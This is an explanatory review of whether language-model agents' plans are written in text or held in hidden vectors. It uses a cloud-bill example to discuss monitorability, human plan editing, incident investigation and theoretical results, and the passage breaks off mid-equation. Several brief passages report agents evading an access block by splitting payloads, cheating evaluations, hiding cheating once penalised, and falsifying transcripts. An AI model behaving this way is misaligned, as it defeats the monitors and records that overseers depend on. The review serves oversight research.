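# Written or latent plans: performance and human auditability in language-model agents

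## What is an agent's subgoal, and what changes when it is no longer text?

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It breaks long tasks into subgoals, which are intermediate objectives it sets itself. Most agents today write their subgoals in ordinary language, which people can read and change. An agent can also store a subgoal as a vector, a long list of numbers inside the network, with no text. That may be faster or more accurate, but people then have no plan to read.

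Take a company that tells an agent to cut its cloud bill, meaning what it pays each month to rent computers and storage. The agent might write this plan:

1. List all the services the company is running.
2. Find the idle ones.
3. Confirm with each owner that the service can go.
4. Shut down the services whose owners agreed.
5. Report the savings.

Each line is a subgoal. A finance manager with no technical training could read the list and see that steps 3 and 4 are in the right order.

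### How a model comes to write a plan

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector and sends the vectors up through a stack of layers, and every layer recalculates them in light of the tokens that came earlier. One trip up the stack is a forward pass. The vectors that the layers compute on the way are hidden states. At the top, the model turns the last hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

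$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the last hidden state at position $t$, $W$ is a matrix that gives every vocabulary entry a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and starts the next pass.

Only that token, not the rest of $h_t$ (often thousands of numbers), goes back to the bottom of the stack. Later passes also consult vectors stored from earlier passes in the key-value (KV) cache, but each layer can look up only what the layers beneath it produced. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information can therefore get from later layers back to earlier ones only through written text. A long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through that text. Researchers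 call the text, which the model uses as scratch paper before it acts or answers, its chain of thought (CoT).

This is the mechanical reason agents' plans are readable at all, but it has limits. A model could use ordinary words with private meanings, though Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they learned to write from human text. A model can also do short reasoning within a single pass, without writing it down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calls the longest computation a system can do without a readable step its opaque serial depth. A plan as simple as the cloud-bill one might well fit within that limit. Models often write such plans down anyway, but this habit is less reliable than if they needed the text to do the reasoning.

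An agent puts the model in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which is text that the surrounding software recognises and runs, such as a request for the list of active servers. The result comes back as more text, called an observation, which the model reads before taking the next step. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, represents the plan as a list of subgoals, $P = [g_1, g_2, \ldots, g_n]$. The agent pursues each $g_i$ through a sequence of observations and actions, $(o_t, a_t, o_{t+1}, \ldots, o_{t+k})$. The full record of a run, including the reasoning text and any messages, is the agent's trajectory.

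In the cloud-bill case, "find the idle ones" might expand into forty tool calls that fetch traffic figures for one server after another. Suppose one server looks idle for four weeks, then turns out to run the payroll on the last day of the month. A good agent then revises its plan. A person can revise it sooner if the agent shows the plan before acting. Anthropic's *Plan mode* describes a setting in which Claude cannot edit files until an engineer accepts its written plan, and the system logs the plan, its revisions and the name of whoever accepted it.

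### The same plan as a vector

The cloud-bill agent could be split into a component that plans and a component that acts. In the text version, the planner writes "confirm with each owner" and the acting component reads it. In the latent version, the planner instead passes the acting component a vector of a few thousand numbers. If training went well, the behaviour is the same and the owners get their messages. But a manager who opens the log to see what the agent intends to do will find pages of numbers such as 0.12, −1.87 and 0.44. No single number stands for "owner", and the manager can no longer strike out step 4, because nobody knows which numbers to change.

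Some robots already work this way. In Figure's *Helix*, a control system for humanoid robots, a planning model with 7 billion parameters (numbers set during training) processes the scene and the spoken-language command seven to nine times a second, and condenses what is relevant into a single vector. A much smaller model, with 80 million parameters, converts that vector into movements 200 times a second. Figure trained the two together, using the acting model's errors to adjust the planning model through the vector. The vector therefore comes to encode whatever helps the acting model move well, and nothing in the training pushes it towards words. Figure's later system, described in *Introducing Helix 02*, uses a sequence of such vectors to control a robot through four minutes of loading and unloading a dishwasher.

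This was a design choice. Google DeepMind (2025) built Gemini Robotics 1.5 with a similar split between planning and acting, but its planning model passes on each step as a natural-language instruction. In both companies' robots, people can still see the original command and the final movements. Figure's design removes the readable instructions in between, which the cloud-bill agent would also lose.

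Some research systems use something closer to a subgoal in the strict sense. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) describes LAGO, which turns one instruction into a series of latent subgoals and predicts them again as the situation changes. *iCLP* (2025) starts with a written plan, which an encoder compresses into entries from a learned codebook. A decoder can turn those entries back into an approximation of the plan. Some latent plans can therefore be turned back into words, though the result might be unreliable if it blurs an important step.

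### Three routes to a latent plan

One route feeds hidden states back across steps. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a system that switches between a language mode and a latent mode. In latent mode, the model skips choosing a token and uses its last hidden state, called a continuous thought, directly as the next input. Training begins with written reasoning and replaces the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages, starting from the front. The training objective scores only the text that comes afterwards, so a continuous thought is never rewarded for matching the words it replaced. One continuous thought can also hold several possible next steps at once. A cloud-bill agent of this kind would read its instruction, go through a few continuous thoughts in place of the five written subgoals,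 and start writing again at its first tool call.

Another route, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, repeats some of the model's layers before producing each token. The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) has two layers that take in the text, four that can repeat, and two that produce the next token. With 32 repetitions, these eight layers perform 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) calls this kind of recurrence vertical and Coconut's kind horizontal, because looping deepens the computation for a single token while Coconut carries vectors along the sequence. The looped model still produces a token after each set of repetitions. An agent built on it might therefore keep writing a five-line plan while making more and more of its important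 decisions in the repeated layers, and a reader of the plan would have no obvious sign of the change.

Vectors can also travel between modules, as in Figure's robots, or between whole agents. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) does the latter with four agents: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. Each agent reasons by feeding back its own hidden states, then passes its KV cache to the next agent, which places it in front of its own. Only the solver writes text. Zou and colleagues ran the method on off-the-shelf open models with no extra training. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) has agents send their last hidden states instead, through a small trained adapter. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) treats such communication as a separate concern, because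 agents could exchange a lot of information by sharing parts of their caches while adding little to the system's opaque serial depth. If one cloud-bill agent found the idle services and another shut them down, nobody could read a latent handover between them.

### A readable plan is not yet a checkable one

Four properties are relevant to whether a plan is safe, and a plan can have some of them without the others, so knowing whether it is written or latent is not enough to judge its safety.

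Legibility is whether a person can read and understand the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores it from 0 to 4 on whether a typical person could follow the reasoning without outside tools. The cloud-bill plan would score 4. The score does not depend on whether the reasoning is good or agrees with the final answer.

A written plan is faithful if it reflects the computation that drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent writes "confirm with each owner" because plans in its training data usually had such a line, but it actually chooses which servers to shut down by looking for two weeks of low traffic. It messages the owners, then starts the shutdowns before anyone has replied. That plan is legible but unfaithful. The reverse is also possible, if an agent writes its plan in a private shorthand that no manager could follow and then carries it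 out exactly.

Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect a given behaviour from the agent's reasoning, actions and outputs. It depends on the overseer as much as on the agent. Some behaviour can be monitored even when the plan is fully latent. For example, a ten-line script could raise an alarm whenever the agent shuts down a server whose owner has not answered. A monitor can also miss a mistake that is written plainly in a faithful plan. If the agent writes that two weeks without traffic means a server is idle, a monitor with no information about monthly payroll runs will not catch the error.

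Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found this sort of gap in reasoning text, though they did not study agents' plans. They had a model look for security flaws in code, then gave a jury of three other models the code, the reasoning, the answer and the correct answer. The jury's grades were 42% accurate, while calling every analysis correct would have been 53% accurate. Across three models, the jury rejected only 4 of 34 wrong analyses. It accepted one that relied on a buffer overflow that could not happen the way the model described. It is less clear whether the reasoning was faithful. When Li and colleagues suppressed a direction in the hidden states that tracked the spotting of flaws, 15 of 59 verdicts changed, but suppressing random directions changed between 5 and 11. The jury's failure does not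 depend on whether the reasoning was faithful, because the jury had everything it needed to judge the analyses.

Auditability, the broadest of these properties, is whether people can establish what an agent planned and why, before or after it acts, and can correct it. It covers most of what Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues want from oversight in *Loss of Oversight*: examining models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. In the payroll server example, the script guarding the server detects the shutdown, and an engineer restores the machine within the hour. If the plan was latent, though, the engineer may never learn whether the agent misread a reply, stopped waiting for one too soon, or never had step 3 as a subgoal, and so cannot tell what to fix. A written plan helps here only if it is faithful and somebody kept it.

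### What is in dispute

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out a chain of conditions for monitoring written reasoning. The reasoning must exist as text, be necessary for hard tasks, be readable by people, and be faithful. The monitor must then catch the harm, and reading the text must reveal more than watching the actions alone. A fully latent plan fails the first condition, though a written plan can still fail any of the others. The last condition matters most for judging what is lost when a plan becomes latent, because a monitor that gets everything it needs from actions alone loses nothing without the text, whereas the engineer who has to explain the payroll incident does.

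Geiping and colleagues argue that squeezing compute-heavy internal reasoning into one word at a time looks wasteful, and that some thinking, such as spatial reasoning, may be hard to put into words. How much latent reasoning would improve performance is an empirical question. AI safety researchers informally use the term "neuralese" for reasoning or communication in vectors that people cannot read. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that some of them have long expected competition to push companies towards it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, reports that they disagree about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning and whether, if it did, monitoring and controlling actions would be enough to prevent harm.

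For now, developers decide how to trade performance against monitorability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors'. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, warns that technical and commercial pressures could end the ability to monitor models' reasoning this way. It adds that other considerations may override several of its own recommendations. Redwood Research wants companies to publish how they make this tradeoff and let outsiders verify it. The company with the cloud bill has no part in the decision, but it bears the loss when the payroll server goes down. Unless the developer discloses the design, the company may not know how much of its agent's planning was written as text.

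## What can people do with a plan written in words?

Suppose the cloud-bill agent writes out its five subgoals and waits. The finance manager reads "find the idle ones", remembers the payroll server, and changes the line to "find the ones with no traffic for two months, including both month ends". The change takes a minute and requires no knowledge of cloud computing. Much of the case for written subgoals is that people can make small corrections like this one.

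### Before the agent acts

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system from Microsoft Research that lets users make such corrections. A lead model, the Orchestrator, drafts a plan as a list of steps. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it (one browses the web, another writes code, and so on). The user can rewrite steps, ask for a new draft or accept the plan, and nothing runs until the user accepts. The Orchestrator also needs the user's approval to replan later.

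Inspecting a plan is most useful when the reader knows something the agent doesn't. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans to look on Amazon for a laptop charger, while the user knows that Microsoft officially sells the charger only on its own site. The request was clear enough and the plan was reasonable, but the user could see that it was wrong before the agent spent any time on it.

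Editing works because the user and the agent share one version of the plan. When the Orchestrator reaches a step that the manager has changed, it reads the edited sentence. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that a plan written as a computer program would be more flexible than a list of sentences, but harder for users to understand.

An edit can also break a plan. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, draw the plan as a graph, with boxes for subtasks and arrows for the results that pass between them. Users can change a box by hand, and the software makes exactly that change. They can also describe what they want and let a model revise the whole plan or a part they select. To test the model's revisions, He and colleagues damaged working plans and gave the model written instructions for repairing them. When the model was given only the selected part, it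 left the rest of the plan unchanged, as intended. But on maths problems, plans repaired this way gave the right answer 54.5% of the time, against 84% when the model rewrote the whole plan. When the repair meant adding a missing step, the figures were 12.8% and 86%.

A new step helps only if the later steps use its result. If the manager asks for a backup before each shutdown, the agent could add the backup but start the shutdown before it finishes. So it's worth rereading the whole plan after changing one line, which is at least possible when the plan is in words.

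The manager might instead veto step 4 and settle for a report on which servers look idle. Magentic-UI also has a guard on individual actions. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system sends the always irreversible actions to the user for approval, and a second model selects which of the possibly irreversible ones to send. A guard like this could let the manager veto shutdowns even if the agent's plan were fully latent, but it would show the requests one at a time, after the agent had already messaged the owners. With a written plan, the manager can reject all the shutdowns at once, before the work starts.

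### Handing the plan to someone else

Magentic-UI treats the user as another agent on the team, so the Orchestrator can assign them steps such as solving a CAPTCHA. In the cloud-bill plan, "confirm with each owner" could go to an operations manager who knows the owners, or to a model from a different company. Magentic-UI can also turn a finished run into a saved plan, which users can edit and run again. *AgentClick* (2026) extends this sort of review to command-line agents on remote machines, so that someone can correct a plan from another device.

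A latent plan is harder to pass on because only a model that can take in its vectors could use it. The operations manager couldn't use it, and a company that switched to another developer's agent would probably have to start again.

### How much does human involvement help?

Mozannar and colleagues measured the benefit with simulated users on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require web browsing, reading files and writing code. Working alone, Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the 162 tasks. It completed 51.9% with a simulated user that had extra information about each task, including a human-written plan for solving it. GPT-4o ran both the agents and this simulated user. With a stronger model as the user but no extra information, the system completed 42.6%.

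This is good evidence that help improves results, but it doesn't isolate the value of an editable plan. The simulated user commented on the plan, answered questions during the task and gave a final answer if the agent had none. It gave the final answer in 18% of tasks in the 51.9% condition, so some of the gain may not come from planning. The simulated user also had a worked solution, which few real users have. Mozannar and colleagues nevertheless regard the results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because the simulated user, unlike a real person, could not step in at any moment. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a better agent might need less help.

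Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, look at what happens once a run has started to go wrong. Their agent operates ordinary desktop software from screenshots and keeps its plan on display as it works. They write the plan at time $t$ as

$$P_t = (C_t, U_t)$$

where $C_t$ is the list of completed steps and $U_t$ the steps still to come. Any revision must satisfy $C_{t+1} = C_t$, so a user can change what the agent does next but can't rewrite what it has done. The system also saves each approved version of the plan with the reason for the change. If the cloud-bill agent shut down the wrong server, the manager could revise the remaining steps, and the mistake would stay in the history.

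Venkatesan and colleagues chose 38 tasks that an earlier agent had reportedly failed. Plover, working alone, failed or only partly completed 26 of them. When they reran those 26 with a person making corrections, 23 improved, including 17 that succeeded completely. The person intervened about twice per task on average, typically for less than half a minute each time. That person was the paper's first author, who knew the system very well, and the paper presents the result as an upper bound. Some runs might also have gone better on a second attempt without help. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that many failures are local errors, such as picking the wrong menu or cell, which a person can correct with a sentence or a mark on the screenshot.

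Ordinary users may check plans less carefully. In a study of 13 people by He and colleagues, most reviewed the plan before running it, but they checked less as they tired.

### After something goes wrong

Written reasoning is also useful for debugging. OpenAI has a model review its internal coding agents' runs, including their chains of thought and tool calls, soon after each run ends. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of runs over five months. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, such as splitting up a payload so that no single step looked suspicious. OpenAI concluded that its prompt had encouraged this and reworded it, which made similar incidents rarer but didn't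 end them. Because the monitor reads actions as well as reasoning, the case doesn't show how much the reasoning helped to find the problem.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* argues that pass-or-fail results can hide both shortcuts and dangerous actions. For example, an agent that cuts a cloud bill by a third would pass a test of savings even if it had not waited for the owners to reply.

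A written plan may also help a formal inquiry, perhaps months later. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of incidents into faults in the system, conditions around it and errors in the agent's own processing. In the payroll case, the developer's instructions might have put too much weight on savings, the traffic tool might have returned only four weeks of data, or the agent might have taken "let me check" for a yes. The list of actions could look nearly the same in all three cases, a message followed by a shutdown, and investigators might need the written reasoning to tell them apart. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack this material, because reporting is voluntary and reasoning text can be sensitive. They want developers and deployers to keep the information investigators need and provide it on request.

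METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants incident investigators to ask how an agent's reasoning evolved, according to The Decoder. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used transcripts that included the agents' reasoning to work out why OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. However, agents had falsified parts of some of those transcripts.

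### Why would the important reasoning be in the text?

A written plan is of little use for these purposes if the agent does its real planning elsewhere. In Magentic-UI, the model writes the plan for its user and may leave things out. The chain of thought is closer to working notes, and Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect it to reveal the model's reasoning.

One reason a written plan can be useful to people checking a model is that a transformer has to put sufficiently long reasoning into text. Korbak and colleagues add that the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model secretly copying itself out of a company's servers, probably require reasoning of that length. A model that had to write in order to plan such an act would leave text that people could read. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) applies this to agents, which he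 expects will have to write out their plans on hard tasks. He thinks researchers have overstated how unfaithful written reasoning is by testing models on problems the models could solve without it.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the necessity argument. The argument implies that some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but that part could be harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden. Some harmful actions, such as shutting down the payroll server, also need very little reasoning.

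For cases like that, the argument rests instead on models' propensity to reason in text even when they don't have to. Models that cheated or sabotaged their tasks have written things like "Let's hack" beforehand. Korbak reports that models often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when researchers tell them to. Training may partly explain this. If it rewards only the final result, it doesn't directly penalise a model for writing down an intention it has learned to keep out of its answers.

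Further training could change this habit. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far depends on the habit and how much on necessity.

### Does reading the reasoning catch more than watching the actions?

An early OpenAI study, led by Bowen Baker in 2025, looked for misbehaviour in the reasoning of AI agents, using models that have long since been replaced. Ezell and colleagues describe one case from the study in which an agent's chain of thought revealed a strategy to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests meant to check its code. Korbak and colleagues cite the study as evidence that monitors can catch more misbehaviour by reading reasoning than by watching actions alone.

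OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this more broadly, with 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In some evaluations, researchers changed the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell why the model's behaviour had changed. Others used problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor had to identify the steps the model had taken. In a third group, the monitor had to predict something the researchers could measure independently, such as whether the model had cheated. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Models did poorly on one test of whether they revealed their reasoning about pleasing the user.

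OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This helped, mostly because the monitor could read the new reasoning that the question produced, which was more informative than the answers alone. An engineer investigating the payroll shutdown could use the same method. The models tested, such as o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, are no longer current. The experiments concern reasoning text in general, so they don't show how much a monitor would learn from a five-line plan.

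### How the advantage could disappear

Korbak and colleagues list four ways in which training or design could make reasoning harder to monitor. One is much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results and could let its writing drift away from readable English. OpenAI found no meaningful decline over two of its large training runs in 2025, but didn't rule one out at greater scale. Another is new architectures that move the reasoning into vectors. The UK AI Security Institute says this would remove one of the strongest current sources of oversight.

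Developers can also damage the text by trying to improve it, for example by rewarding reasoning for being short or inoffensive. Training the answers to look good may also change the reasoning indirectly, because the same network writes both. If developers keep using a monitor to find and fix opportunities for cheating, they may end up with models whose cheating the monitor doesn't detect.

Baker's study tested direct pressure. When OpenAI penalised models for reasoning about cheating, the models could learn to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. If the cloud-bill agent's developer finds it writing "the owner is slow to reply, so I'll shut the server down anyway" and trains it not to write such sentences, the agent might learn to wait for the owner. It might also learn to leave the sentence out and still shut the server down, and the finance manager would see the same plan either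 way.

Korbak and colleagues leave room for training on reasoning. They argue that some forms of it might make models substantially safer, and that a firm commitment to preserve today's chains of thought could rule those out. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding what to train and release.

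## What is lost when a plan is squeezed into tokens?

Writing plans in words may make agents less capable, and the usual argument for this is about how little information a token can carry. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536:

$$\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17 \text{ bits} \qquad\qquad 4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bits}$$

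The model computes a vector nearly 3,900 times the size of a token, then sends only the token back to the first layer. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* cites a similar calculation from AI 2027, a forecast of how AI might develop. It also paraphrases the researcher Eric Drexler, saying it would be odd if machines able to use such vectors worked best with symbols for the sounds of human speech.

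Seventeen bits is the most a token can carry. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* that a token carries only as much information as there was uncertainty about it. If a model gives "owner" a 99% probability of being the next word, the token it writes carries, on average, at most a quarter of a bit.

The figure for the vector is more misleading because it measures storage, and a network can use only the differences that its later layers reliably pick up. Changing the last digit of a few numbers will usually change nothing. Gozeten and colleagues give a bound for one way of using the space, storing a set of $B$ tokens from a vocabulary of $v$ in one vector. To read the set back reliably in the worst case, the vector's width $d$ must grow at least in proportion to $B \log(v/B)$. If the bound's unknown constant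 were 1, a vector of 4,096 numbers could hold about 500 tokens from the 128,000-token vocabulary. That is roughly 4,000 bits, a sixteenth of the raw figure but still more than 200 written tokens can carry.

The limit also appeared in very small models. The task was to put a plus or minus sign in front of each of four digits so that the total was as small as possible without going below zero. There are 16 possible combinations of signs. A model with vectors of width 16 got about 55% right whether it tracked one combination or all 16, and did best, at 67%, when it tracked eight. At width 32, a model that tracked all 16 got 99% right.

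Much of what the model computed also stays available in the KV cache, so the token is a bottleneck mainly for results that reach the last layers and need more processing by the first ones. Some of what the model discards there may not matter, if the vocabulary already divides the possible vectors into categories that are useful to people and models.

### What written steps add

Theorists measure what is lost in the bottleneck by treating a transformer as a machine that reads a problem of length $n$ and answers yes or no. They ask which problems a model with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length.

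*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results on which problems a transformer can solve. Without written steps, and with numbers of realistic precision, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates. The proof replaces each layer with a small circuit. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the full circuit, and a longer input makes it wider but not deeper.

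That is a handicap when each step of a problem depends on the one before. The standard example is reachability, the problem of deciding whether you can get from one node of a graph to another by following its arrows. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) explains that, under common conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this for graphs of every size. But the same paper proves that, without writing out any reasoning, some transformer with $d$ layers can solve it for graphs of up to $2^{(d-20)/2}$ nodes. With 60 layers, that is about a million nodes.

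Training might not find those weights. Deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s is well within TC⁰, yet Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that real transformers struggle to learn it on long strings unless they can write intermediate steps.

Written steps add power roughly as follows, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta. The last two rows assume a slightly idealised form of attention.

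| Written steps, for an input of length $n$ | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | Every linear-time problem, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Any polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The text works as memory. To prove the last row, theorists have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape. Each token records what the machine just wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the moves to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote.

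More steps keep helping. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that for any reasonable number of steps $r(n) \ge n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

where $\mathrm{CoT}(r(n))$ is the set of problems that transformers can solve in about $r(n)$ written steps. Going from $n$ steps to $n^{1.01}$ therefore brings new problems within reach. Sometimes there is no shortcut either. In a simplified model where each attention head looks at a single position, Amiri and colleagues prove that the even-or-odd problem needs a number of written steps proportional to the length of the string.

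Reasoning in text can be slow, but a model that can write enough text can already solve any polynomial-time problem. The gain to look for from latent reasoning is therefore fewer steps.

### Following every branch at once

The best-known result of this kind is about reachability. Suppose the cloud-bill agent wants to know what will break if it shuts down server S. It has a map of eight services, with an arrow from one service to another if the second stops working when the first does:

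S→A, S→B, A→C, A→D, B→E, E→P, W→D

P is payroll and W is the public website. Exactly one of them will go down with S, and the agent has to report which one.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that a transformer with only two layers can answer such questions with continuous thoughts. The first layer copies the two ends of each arrow onto a marker for that arrow. In the second, the current thought picks out every arrow that starts at a node it already contains, and adds the nodes those arrows point to. A filter then removes faint traces of other nodes and makes the remaining weights equal. After $c$ steps the thought is

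$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

where $V_c$ is the set of nodes reachable in at most $c$ steps and $u_v$ is the vector for node $v$. For the eight services:

| Step | Nodes in the thought | Weight on each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | 1 |
| 1 | S, A, B | 0.58 |
| 2 | S, A, B, C, D, E | 0.41 |
| 3 | S, A, B, C, D, E, P | 0.38 |

After three steps the weight on P is 0.38 and the weight on W is 0, so the answer is payroll.

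If the agent writes out its search instead, following one branch at a time in alphabetical order, it goes from S to A to C, back to A, on to D, back through A to S, and then to B, E and P. That takes nine moves, but it would have taken three if the agent had tried B first. The agent could also follow every branch in text by writing down the whole frontier, "A, B; then C, D, E; then P". But this takes at least one token for every node, while the continuous version processes a whole row of nodes at each step. The written search leaves a record of the route, S to B to E to P, which the manager may want to see, whereas the final vector contains only the set of services that will fail.

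In general, the continuous version needs as many steps as the graph's diameter $D$, the greatest distance from any node to another it can reach. For written reasoning, the best known result Zhu and colleagues cite is about $n^2$ steps for $n$ nodes. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes one such procedure for an abstract model of a language model. For each node it visits, the procedure writes an entry for every node in the graph, recording whether an arrow leads there. Eight nodes can take about 64 entries, most of which record that there is no arrow.

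This comparison overstates the continuous version's advantage, because nobody has shown that text needs $n^2$ steps. Zhu and colleagues leave that question open, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) had already suggested that some quadratic bounds might be reduced to roughly linear ones. Using a simplified model of attention, Amiri and colleagues give written solutions to reachability whose length is nearly proportional to that of the graph's description. On a map with only a few arrows per service, this is far fewer than $n^2$ steps. The advantage also depends on branching. If the services formed a single line, the continuous thoughts would have to follow it one node at a time, as the text would.

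The proof also assumes that every node has its own token and that the tokens' vectors are all at right angles, which requires a width on the order of the vocabulary size. A model with 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions is too narrow for that, though Zhu and colleagues say that vectors nearly at right angles would need fewer dimensions. The proof further assumes that inputs have a maximum length and that exactly one of two candidates is reachable. Zhu and colleagues chose the weights by hand.

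They also trained a two-layer model from scratch on small graph puzzles, and it solved nearly all of them. Its continuous thoughts were closer to the vectors of reachable nodes than to those of unreachable ones, although its training examples showed only one correct path. This suggests that something like parallel search can emerge from training.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, doubt that latent models need such a search. They fine-tuned small pretrained models with Coconut and with CODI, a related method, then cut the latent reasoning short. On two sets of logic puzzles of the same general kind, the models almost always gave the same answer even with no continuous thoughts. When a single model learned from the same data to answer both directly and after latent reasoning, the advantage of latent reasoning almost disappeared. The models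 might still search in parallel while reading the question, and a two-layer model has less capacity to do that than the models Dilgren and Wiegreffe used. Still, a vector's resemblance to a search frontier is weak evidence that the model relies on that vector.

### Depth against size

Xu and Sato (2025) give a more general account in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. They describe a computation as a network of small operations. Its size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Written reasoning can carry out the computation in a number of steps proportional to its size, while latent reasoning needs a number proportional to its depth, provided the model is large enough to do many operations in parallel.

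Suppose an agent already has the traffic figures for 1,000 servers and wants to count the idle ones. This takes thousands of operations, but the chains of dependent operations are short because the agent can check each server independently. Latent reasoning should do well on this task. If each server's figures determined how to read the next one's, the longest chain would be about as long as the total number of operations, and latent reasoning would lose most of its advantage.

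Xu and Sato prove a strict gap when the number of steps grows like a power of $\log n$, assuming that deeper circuits of the relevant kind can do more than shallower ones. They also trained small models to decide reachability on 32-node graphs. A looped transformer reached 99% accuracy with six loops, while written reasoning reached 88% with 32 steps and needed 64 to reach 100%.

In theory, looped models can follow more than one arrow per loop. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a construction that joins paths end to end, roughly doubling the distance covered with each loop, so a path of 1,000 arrows takes about ten loops. It needs vectors with twice as many dimensions as the graph has nodes. In practice, trained models can be less reliable. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a small looped model trained on paths of up to five arrows handled paths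 of eight perfectly if it had enough loops, but did no better than chance at ten.

Fewer steps don't always mean less computation. A looped transformer recalculates the whole sequence on every loop, while ordinary generation reuses its cache and computes one new position per step. Xu and Sato defend counting steps by arguing that the waiting time is similar, since generating text leaves much of the hardware idle while data arrives from memory.

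In one method from Gozeten and colleagues, the model samples $K$ tokens at each step and feeds back the average of their vectors. They prove that one such run estimates the model's final answer about as well as $K$ separate written runs. The proof assumes that the lines of reasoning don't interact and that each step depends only on the last token and the question. Where that holds, a developer could get much the same benefit by running the agent $K$ times in text. This would take more compute, but people could read all $K$ attempts.

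### What tokens are good for

Choosing a token also cleans up errors. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, consider small disturbances in a model's calculations, too small to change which token scores highest. If the model always writes the top-scoring token, it writes the same text as it would have without them, and the next step starts clean. A continuous thought carries the disturbance forward. If each step multiplies existing errors by $L$ and adds fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each of $d$ numbers, the expected squared error after $M$ steps is

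$$\mathbb{E}\,\|E_M\|^2 = \frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^2}\, d\sigma^2$$

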